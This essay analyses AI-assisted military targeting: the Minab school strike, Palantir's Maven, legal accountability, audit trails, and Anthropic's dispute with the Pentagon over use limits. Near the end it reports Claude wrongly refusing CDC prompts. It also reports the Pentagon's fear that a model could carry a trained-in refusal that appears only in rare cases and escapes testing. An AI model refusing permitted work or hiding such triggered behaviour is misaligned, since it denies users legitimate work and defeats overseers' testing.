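A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The spokesperson also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts supported part of this, saying the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information that goes into Maven. But they added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, some of them at Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running. They could presumably have told the staff what Maven didn't check, though nobody has said publicly whether they did.

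After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. According to a person familiar with the matter, it looks for factors that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies "that human review may have missed". The person said the tool had already caught some anomalies.

The tool suggests that the check some staff had wrongly expected was technically feasible, though it doesn't prove that Palantir had a duty to provide one earlier. It's unclear how well the tool works, because the only evidence comes from one unnamed person who gave no figures for errors caught, errors missed or false alarms. The tool may also use only the sources already connected to Maven. If the system that held the 2019 note isn't one of them, the tool won't find the note.

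### The UN mission's finding and the American response

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts that the Human Rights Council created in 2022, published its conclusions in September 2026. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that in Minab and Lamerd the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The mission described the school as clearly identifiable. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

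"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report isn't binding, as the Hindustan Times notes. The mission also called on the United States to compensate the victims fully and ensure that such acts don't happen again.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report and said the strike was still under investigation. A senior administration official told Bloomberg, "The United States does not target civilians." That doesn't address the finding, which was about an indiscriminate attack and a failure to verify. A person briefed on the military's preliminary assessment told CBS News that it found the United States "likely" responsible but concluded that it had not targeted the school intentionally (*U.N.-backed experts allege U.S. war crimes in Iran*). Central Command denied responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

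President Trump went further than the Pentagon in March by suggesting that Iran might have hit the school, saying that "other nations have Tomahawks". Iran has none, according to Just Security, and the United States was the only country in the war known to operate them. In July, Trump told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials later told Bloomberg that the investigation had by then been nearly complete for some time, and that some Pentagon personnel had known within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible.

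Just Security, writing before the investigation was complete, agreed with the mission about verification but not about the war crime. It argued that relying on data this old for a fixed building was hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible", but that a war crime normally requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence isn't enough.

The disagreement partly depends on what commanders knew. Just Security assumed that nobody in the targeting process had known the building was a school, and nothing published since contradicts that. But CNN's report suggests that commanders knew some records were out of date and chose not to wait for a review. If the school's record was one of them, "beyond negligence" is more plausible, although a warning that a record is old is different from a warning that children are in the building.

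### Four changes that might have stopped the strike

Slower approval alone would probably not have been enough, but it would have given staff time to recheck the records that carried warnings. Suppose 200 of 1,000 targets had warnings (200 is an invented figure) and each recheck took 45 minutes. Twenty reviewers could finish in less than one 12-hour shift.

Postponing the strike on this one building would also have had little downside. The naval base was a lawful target, and video shows a Tomahawk hitting it the same day. Surprising Iran was a reason to attack many sites at once, but it didn't require hitting every building on the list at the same time.

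A linked database would have shown the 2019 remark to the people who built the target list. That might have been enough if the remark was clear and someone read it. But the later reviewers changed nothing, and CNN's sources say commanders approved strikes despite warnings already in the system. A link would have worked better with a rule that an unresolved note blocks a nomination until a named officer has looked at new evidence and recorded an answer.

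An automated check against public maps is the change most likely to have caught this error. The school was in open mapping data, so a program could have compared its location with the coordinates on the target list. Some targeting experts have proposed a check like this, using services such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for human review. Suppose it flagged 150 of the 1,000 targets because a map showed a school, clinic or mosque within 100 meters. At 20 minutes each, reviewers would need 50 hours, or about four people for one long shift.

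An enemy could label a barracks as a school on a public map to protect it, so a map entry should prompt a closer look but not settle what the building is. Public maps also have gaps, so checking them would miss a clinic that opened last month and hasn't been mapped.

The remaining safeguard, a second reviewer with fresh imagery, could have caught both the school and the unlisted clinic, but fresh imagery may matter less than it seems to. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The soccer pitch and painted walls were visible by 2018, so the old pictures may have shown them, depending on the resolution and angle. People who had already read "Revolutionary Guard facility" may not have recognized them as signs of a school.

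The second reviewer should therefore judge the pictures before seeing the label, as the West Point cadets did. A reviewer who did so would have had a good chance of recognizing a school, or at least of asking why the site had play markings and its own gates to the street. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 330 hours, which 28 people could cover in one 12-hour shift. Since many of the sites had been on American lists for years, Central Command could have spread the work over the months before the war.

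## Who answers when an AI-assisted strike goes wrong?

Suppose the warehouse beside the railway line held flour after all, and the strike killed twelve people on the night shift. An analyst had labeled the building military years earlier, a company's software ranked it, and an officer approved it after a few minutes with the file because a commander had set a pace that allowed no more. Each of them contributed to the deaths, but a court would probably convict none of them, and the families would have no reliable way to get compensation or even an explanation.

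### The officer who approved the strike

Guilt under war-crimes law depends on what the officer intended and knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers intentional attacks on civilians and attacks that the attacker knows will do clearly excessive civilian harm. An officer who believed the warehouse held rockets meets neither test, and the United States hasn't joined the court. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a lower standard in the Galić case, where it counted reckless attacks on civilians as willful ones. An officer is reckless if they see a serious risk that the target is civilian and attack regardless.

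The recklessness test is hard to apply to software with a known error rate. If 2% of nominations are wrong and an officer approves 500 of them, about ten approvals will be mistakes, and the officer may know it. But a court judges each attack separately, and in each one the officer accepted only a 2% risk. The case for recklessness is much stronger if the file on the warehouse included a warning that the label was out of date, because the officer then ignored a doubt about that building.

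Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, defends the high bar for criminal liability in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She writes that if no one acts willfully, no one should be criminally liable for wartime acts. American military law is stricter, since a court-martial can convict someone of dereliction of duty for simple neglect. But the court would compare an accused officer with a reasonably careful person in the same job. Before the Minab strike, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old records. If most of a staff believes this, an officer who believes it too will not look unusually careless. The officer's superiors also usually decide whether to bring such a charge.

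### The commander

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit if the superior knew about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Ignorance isn't always a defense. The Rome Statute also covers military commanders who should have known, and the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether the superior had information that gave reason to inquire.

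The doctrine of command responsibility fits a general who ignores reports of a massacre, but not the warehouse strike, because an officer who made an honest mistake committed no crime for the commander to answer for. Software can't commit a crime either, so a commander who tolerates a 2% error rate doesn't know of crimes just by knowing about the errors.

Prosecutors would do better to look at the commander's own decisions, such as skipping target vetting or approving a list despite warnings. CNN's sources say senior commanders did the latter in Iran. If that is right, prosecutors wouldn't need command responsibility, but they would still have to prove what each commander knew about a particular record.

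### The analysts

Criminal law barely covers the analysts, who may have written their reports years before anyone considered a strike, but their employers can still discipline them. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

In the warehouse case, it is hard to say whom to discipline. The 2018 label was reasonable when the analyst wrote it, and the mistake was that nobody updated it over the next eight years. Punishing people for old entries could also give analysts a reason to keep quiet about mistakes they find in their own earlier work.

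### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone meant to break the law. Failing to take feasible precautions is itself a breach, so a strike can make the United States responsible even if no individual committed a war crime. Crootof is right that a state owes nothing under these rules without a wrongful act, but this exempts it only for accidents in which its forces did everything the law required.

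The larger obstacle is finding a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. Iran was able to sue over Iran Air Flight 655 because a 1955 treaty between the two countries gave the court jurisdiction. They settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The United States has since terminated the treaty, so the families in Minab don't have that option.

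American courts offer little more. The Federal Tort Claims Act generally allows people to sue the government for negligence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* explains. But it excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country.

### The supplier

A company has no such immunity of its own, but judges have given military contractors partial protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer over its outward-opening escape hatch, a design the government had ordered. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

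A federal appeals court went much further in *Saleh v. Titan* (2009). Iraqis held at Abu Ghraib prison had sued the companies that supplied interrogators and interpreters there. The court barred claims against any contractor integrated into combat activities under military command, without asking whether the military had ordered the conduct.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that broader rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Winston Hencely, an American soldier, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when an Afghan employee on Bagram Airfield set off a suicide vest. The Army found that the contractor, Fluor, had supervised the man poorly and broken base rules. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Boyle protects a contractor only when the government directed the specific conduct the lawsuit challenges. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without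 deciding whether Fluor must pay.

The ruling matters for targeting software, though no court has yet applied it to any. Suppose the platform dropped the date from the warehouse's record. If the Pentagon specified this and the company warned of the danger, Boyle would probably protect the company. If the company sold its standard product and the contract didn't mention dates, the case resembles one the Court discussed, in which the government specifies an air conditioner's cooling power but not how to build it. A lawsuit over a missing safety feature could go ahead. If the families' real complaint is that the commander was careless, they are challenging a military decision, and a court would probably still dismiss the claim against the company.

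If the families got past the shield, they would still have to show that the company owed them a duty and that the missing date caused the strike, even though an officer approved it. They would also need classified records, which the government can often withhold. Hencely had an Army report that blamed the contractor. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that Fluor would try to blame the military, demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. That process would burden the military, but it might be the only way for the families of people killed in a strike to learn what happened.

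In an article published the day after the ruling, Crootof claims that contractors "are indemnified from product liability". That claim was too broad even under Boyle, which never protected a supplier whose product failed to meet the government's specifications.

### Kabul, 2021

The American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, shows how the military handles a mistake when no court is involved, although AI was not a deciding factor in the strike. The military followed a white Toyota Corolla, concluded that it carried explosives for an attack on the airport evacuation, and fired a missile. The strike killed Zemerai Ahmadi and nine members of his family, including seven children, according to OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021). In September, the Department of Defense admitted that the strike was a "tragic mistake".

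Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the review, and his team had the same intelligence as the strike team. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reported that he found no violation of law and no criminal negligence, and that he blamed an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. He said the causes included confirmation bias and poor communication, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reported that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed the child at the time.

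Said left discipline to the chain of command. General Frank McKenzie, who headed Central Command, found no grounds for punishment, according to VOA's *US Military Will Not Punish Personnel Over Deadly Errant Strike in Kabul* (2021). The head of Special Operations Command agreed, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice. McKenzie, a commander responsible for the operation, therefore helped decide whether anyone under him should be punished.

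Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that the published information didn't justify clearing personnel of criminal recklessness or negligence. Said's full report is classified, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The family had received no compensation by February 2022, according to Human Rights Watch (2022).

The U.S. military sometimes disciplines people when a strike goes wrong. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, investigators found 16 people at fault, including a two-star general. Their superiors suspended one officer from command, sent six people to counseling, issued seven letters of reprimand and ordered two people to retrain, according to Verdict (2021), a legal commentary site. Nobody faced a criminal trial. VOA describes individual accountability for such strikes as rare.

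The Pentagon attributed the failures in Kabul partly to a lack of time, because the crew believed it was acting in self-defense. That excuse would be much weaker for the warehouse strike. "Deliberate" strikes, the American default, typically require at least 24 hours of preparation, according to Lawfare's 2022 article *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*. But investigators could just as easily find that everyone made small errors and nobody was negligent, and AI adds more people and companies to share the blame.

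### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow described a version of this problem in "Killer Robots", a 2007 paper about autonomous weapons. He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He then considers who that could be. The programmers may have warned of the weapon's limits, and they can't predict everything a learning machine will do. The commander can't control which target the weapon chooses. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it means nothing. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use the weapon if none of them can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.

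If the drone that hunts for rocket launchers above the railway hits a school bus, it seems unfair to blame its designers if they disclosed the risk. But the commander chose to launch it, knowing roughly how often it makes mistakes. We hold people responsible for risks they choose to impose, even when they can't predict who will suffer. A commander who fires inaccurate artillery into a town can't escape blame by saying that nobody could know where each shell would land. Sparrow's argument is strongest when a weapon behaves in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

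His premise is also very demanding. In 2016 the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared autonomous weapons with other engineering, where we accept that a well-built bridge may occasionally collapse without anyone deserving blame. They argued that a blameless death needn't rule out using a weapon if it is reliable enough and someone sets the acceptable risk responsibly. I find this persuasive for a single rare failure, but an armed force that keeps having the same kind of failure deserves blame, even if each failure would be blameless on its own.

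With decision support, a person approves every strike, so someone can always be held responsible, but that person may take too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she argued, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame to protect the technological system. For example, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

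An officer with seven minutes per target could easily end up in the same position. Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". If the officer couldn't see that the label was eight years old, punishing them would be unfair and would leave the label in place for the next strike.

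But the Kabul strike doesn't fit Elish's pattern, since the Pentagon blamed the process and punished nobody. After the Kunduz strike, the military disciplined people up to the rank of general. The American record suggests that the approving officer is more likely to escape blame along with everyone else than to take all of it. This could change if a supplier and a command both have a strong interest in calling a failure "human error".

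### Crootof's case for making institutions pay

Crootof argues that the problem in Minab was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it, and that the military already had the tools to reduce such mistakes. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed fewer civilians, their rate of success rose.

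Later official disclosures about Minab support her main claim, because people created the old label and left it uncorrected. But her title draws too sharp a line between the Pentagon and AI. Staff relied on Maven to detect stale data, and Maven made it possible to prepare the list faster. The Pentagon is responsible for both because it chose how to use the software, but investigators still need to know what the software contributed so they can fix it.

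In earlier academic work, she proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for civilian harm in war even when its forces had acted lawfully. Victims wouldn't have to prove intent or find the guilty officer. The payments would also give the state a financial reason to prevent mistakes.

Owing compensation for each death could give a state a strong financial reason to check targets. Suppose it owed $200,000 per death, about what an airline must pay regardless of fault. A strike that killed 156 people would then cost it about $31 million. Reviewing 1,000 targets a second time would take 28 people one 12-hour shift, or about $34,000 at $100 an hour per person. The review would pay for itself if it had even a one in 900 chance of preventing such a strike. But this incentive works only if the compensation comes from the budget of the people who decide on the checks, because a command that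 skips the review loses no money if the Treasury pays.

An enemy could exploit such a rule by placing rockets among civilians and letting the other side pay for the deaths. A fixed payment might also look like a fee for killing people. States that wouldn't agree on a treaty about autonomous weapons in November are unlikely to accept open-ended liability for their wars. I think war torts would be a good way to compensate families, but they are less certain to change how commanders behave, because that depends largely on whose budget pays.

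### The American civilian-harm programme

The tools Crootof has in mind come mainly from the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which the Pentagon adopted in August 2022. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by September 2025. It included a center of expertise, a shared database of incidents, and training for "red teams", which challenge a proposed identification before a strike. The earlier suggestion that an officer should argue that a target is civilian was therefore close to existing policy.

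The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the department had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives by February 2025 (the body of the report and its appendix give different counts) but had fully met none by September 2025. Some of the delay predated the current administration. Many offices struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee didn't assign responsibility for each action until December 2024.

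The reversal came after February 2025, when two senior officials proposed cutting or ending much of the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but offices stopped work anyway. The Army ended funding for the database, which was due to open that October, and for red-team instructors. The center shrank from 40 people to nine, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The policy formally remains in force but lacks many of the people and tools needed to carry it out, so Crootof goes slightly too far when she writes that the Pentagon scrapped the policies and closed the institutions.

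The inspector general warned that the department may be failing to comply with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security says the department is violating both the policy and the law. The center's former head of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). The under secretary for policy rejected the inspector general's recommendation to write a compliance plan. He replied that the center met the law because it still had full-time staff, and that the programme should reflect the current leadership's priorities. His first argument is weak because the law also gives the center specific tasks, and the canceled database was meant to serve three of the center's nine legal purposes.

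The center has meanwhile built an AI assistant that helps staff assess the civilian environment. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut assessment time by 97%, enough to reduce a ten-hour task to 18 minutes. A defense official told The Intercept that a related tool, built with Maven, gave civilians a better layer of protection. That could be true, but The Intercept's account includes no accuracy figures, and a faster assessment is worse if it misses a school that a slower one would have found.

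The cuts also affect what the military can learn after a strike. In May, Admiral Cooper said Central Command had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. He knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties in Iran, where 13,629 munitions had been used. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents there. Many of its reports may be wrong or incomplete, but a single investigation can't show which.

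### "No way of knowing"

Even when the military admits a death, it may be unable to tell what part AI played. When Airwars asked Central Command about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed during the February 2024 strikes in Iraq, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process" (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes that its technology chief had linked to AI.

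The first answer may mean only that nobody looked. Airwars has read hundreds of American harm assessments and found that they record whether civilians died but do not examine the technology used to choose the target. The second answer is narrower than some critics suggest. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) presents it as a statement that nobody can determine whether AI was used, but the quoted words concern one strike and one official's list. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence that explained nothing about the strike. His brother says they received no payment.

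### What an audit trail must record

An adequate audit trail would let an investigator work out who, or what, made the mistake. For the warehouse it would need at least the following:

| Record | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Every source behind the label, with the date of the last observation | Was the intelligence wrong, or merely old? |
| Model version, settings, inputs and output | Did the software make an error, and did an update cause it? |
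| The screen as the officer saw it, including any warnings | Did the officer override a warning or never receive one? |
| Files opened, time spent, objections and reasons for approval | Did the officer actually check the target? |
| Deadline, number of targets waiting and staff on duty | Did the commander leave enough time? |
| Later evidence of what the building contained | Was the decision right? |

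The third row would help most in Minab, because a warning can exist in the database without ever reaching the officer's screen.

The USS Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner shows the value of recorded system data. Without it, Navy investigators might have believed the crew members who reported that the airliner was descending. Accounts of the cause still differ. Crootof blames automation bias and says the ship's combat system mislabeled the airliner as a fighter, whereas Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected a correct identification. These opposite failures call for opposite remedies.

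Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a complex model reached a recommendation. A record of the inputs and output, saved at the time, still shows what the model did, which is usually enough to decide whether an officer was right to rely on it.

If investigators look at how many files an officer opened, busy reviewers might click through all of them without reading, just to make the log look good. Supervisors should therefore compare the log with how often the reviewer catches errors in test cases.

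### Disclosure, audits and a pause

Reformers have proposed three ways to use these records. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly answered any of them, so most of the objections below are ones its officials would probably make.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the September hearing that the Pentagon should disclose AI involvement in its annual civilian casualty reports to Congress. These reports count cases in which the Pentagon judges, from the available information, that civilians were more likely than not killed or injured. Adding a line about AI would take almost no work if the audit trail existed.

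A yes or no wouldn't tell Congress much, however, because nearly every answer would be yes. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The reports should list what the software did in each case, such as nominating the target or estimating casualties, and how many strikes used it that way without known harm. Officials could object that this would help enemies, and details of how a model failed might, but yearly totals wouldn't help anyone build a better decoy. The bigger weakness is that disclosure covers only the deaths the military has investigated.

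Audits of ordinary strikes would help with that. In 2022, Lawfare proposed auditing strikes afterward, mainly to deter units from labeling attacks as self-defense to get around the targeting process. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the hearing that the Pentagon should check whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. Auditors could use a fairly small random sample. If they examined 300 strikes and found six misidentified buildings, they could estimate an error rate of 2%, with a plausible range of about 1 to 4%.

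Auditing past strikes could take analysts away from the next day's targets, and the Joint Staff told the inspector general that hurrying its lessons-learned process would risk the quality of the results. But auditors can come from outside the command and start months later, as long as the records survive. They often won't be able to find out what a destroyed building held, and they should count those cases separately instead of assuming that the strike was correct.

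The third proposal is the "civilian stop rule" in the Foreign Policy In Focus article. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. The idea comes from software companies, which stop releasing new versions when a service has failed too often. The Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending military AI when there are doubts about its reliability or legality.

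Commanders would have good reasons to resist a broad version of the rule. If one strike in 1,000 caused grave harm, a force hitting 340 targets a day would trigger the rule about every three days. The enemy could invent incidents to switch off a system that was working. Without the system, staff might go back to slower methods that make more mistakes per target. Waiting for a firm finding wouldn't work, because it could take too long. The Pentagon took more than a year to publicly acknowledge al-Rawi's death, and a war may be over by then.

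A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. After Minab, Central Command could have kept using Maven while suspending strikes on fixed buildings whose records nobody had checked against recent imagery. It could have lifted the suspension for each building once a reviewer had looked at a current image of it. The rule would have exempted targets that posed an immediate threat.

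## Can a supplier set limits on how the military uses its AI?

A supplier can write use restrictions into a contract, but the military can refuse to sign and buy from another company. Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, insisted on two restrictions in early 2026, and the Pentagon stopped using its products. Its competitors signed contracts that let the Pentagon do whatever the law allows, though some included conditions. The dispute led to two lawsuits, and the court record shows that a supplier may know little about what the military does with its software.

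### The two restrictions

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, in March 2025. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

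The Pentagon didn't treat these restrictions as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The disagreement began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memorandum then required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

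Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft terms for three months. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the act would treat Claude as essential to national security, even though the designation would treat its maker as a danger to it.

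Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defense.

Both men allowed up to six months to phase Claude out. The war with Iran began the next day. In March the Pentagon was still using Claude to support the bombing, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The negotiations also continued. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

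### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth made the designation under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
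| First ruling | March 26: designation blocked for the time being | April 8: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. She wrote that the record "strongly suggests" the government's stated reasons were a pretext for retaliation, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The injunction restored the situation as it was before February 27 but left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers.

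The appeals court in Washington was more deferential, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep barring its contractors from using Claude in their work for it, despite the California injunction.

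Lin's August ruling went against the government on most points. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Lin rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

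The Washington judges ruled the opposite way on September 25, partly because the law they applied is worded differently. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

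The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and that Claude was no longer in Maven. On October 13 Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are thin evidence for a prediction.

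Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two limits were sensible. As the law stood in late November, a supplier could insist on limits and criticize the government for rejecting them. The Pentagon could refuse to buy, and under the September ruling it could also keep that supplier's products out of its contractors' military work.

### Is the model ready?

Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote in January that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and weren't an attempt to second-guess military expertise. Aircraft makers similarly publish maximum speeds, and air forces don't treat those limits as a veto over their operations.

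Suppose the force flying the drone above the railway wants to be 95% sure that a target is a rocket launcher before it strikes. If Anthropic's tests show that Claude is right only 80% of the time when it identifies a launcher, the company has good reason to say that Claude shouldn't choose the drone's targets without a person checking.

But a limit based on reliability should end when the model becomes reliable enough, and the argument leaves open who decides when that is. The Pentagon could test Claude on military images and find it 97% accurate. Amodei didn't claim that such weapons would always be unacceptable. In his February 26 statement, he said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but it hadn't accepted. A contract could have built on that offer by setting a test with an agreed pass mark and ending the ban once Claude passed.

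On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can buy some location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. Few agencies ever had enough analysts to combine such records into a profile of every resident, but a language model could do much of that work. Better models make this problem worse, so the objection has little to do with whether Claude is ready. It is a political judgment about a gap in the law, and Anthropic has no special authority on that. But like any company, Anthropic is free to decline a sale, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

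### Calling the supplier during an operation

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the country fights. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon has also said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the two sides were arguing mainly about who decides and about uses the Pentagon might want later.

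The best evidence for the Pentagon's worry is Michael's sworn statement that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company to grant an exception. Even if no call were needed, an officer would have to guess whether "lethal autonomous warfare" covers a supervised air defense that fires by itself, and might hold back out of caution. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, officers would also need to remember which model they could use for which task.

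Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, that an essential vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses. A clearer contract could remove much of this uncertainty by listing the air defenses that the restriction doesn't cover, or by letting a commander act in an emergency and explain afterwards.

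The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, so it couldn't switch Claude off during a battle. Michael had warned of a shutdown in a declaration dated March 17, but he dropped the claim in one dated March 24. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might alter a future version before delivering it.

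The appeals court's majority accepted this second fear as reasonable. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work, and noted that the company admits to training restrictions into the model. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The record also includes a harmless case of unwanted refusals in 2025, when Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing suggested malice.

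The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version of Claude before deployment. If testers try 3,000 realistic prompts and see no unwanted refusals, they can be 95% confident that the refusal rate on similar prompts is below 0.1%. They could still miss a refusal designed to appear only in some rare situation, so the fear of one is technically reasonable. But the same fear applies to every company that trains a model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. The risk is a better reason to test every model and keep a second supplier ready than to blacklist one company.

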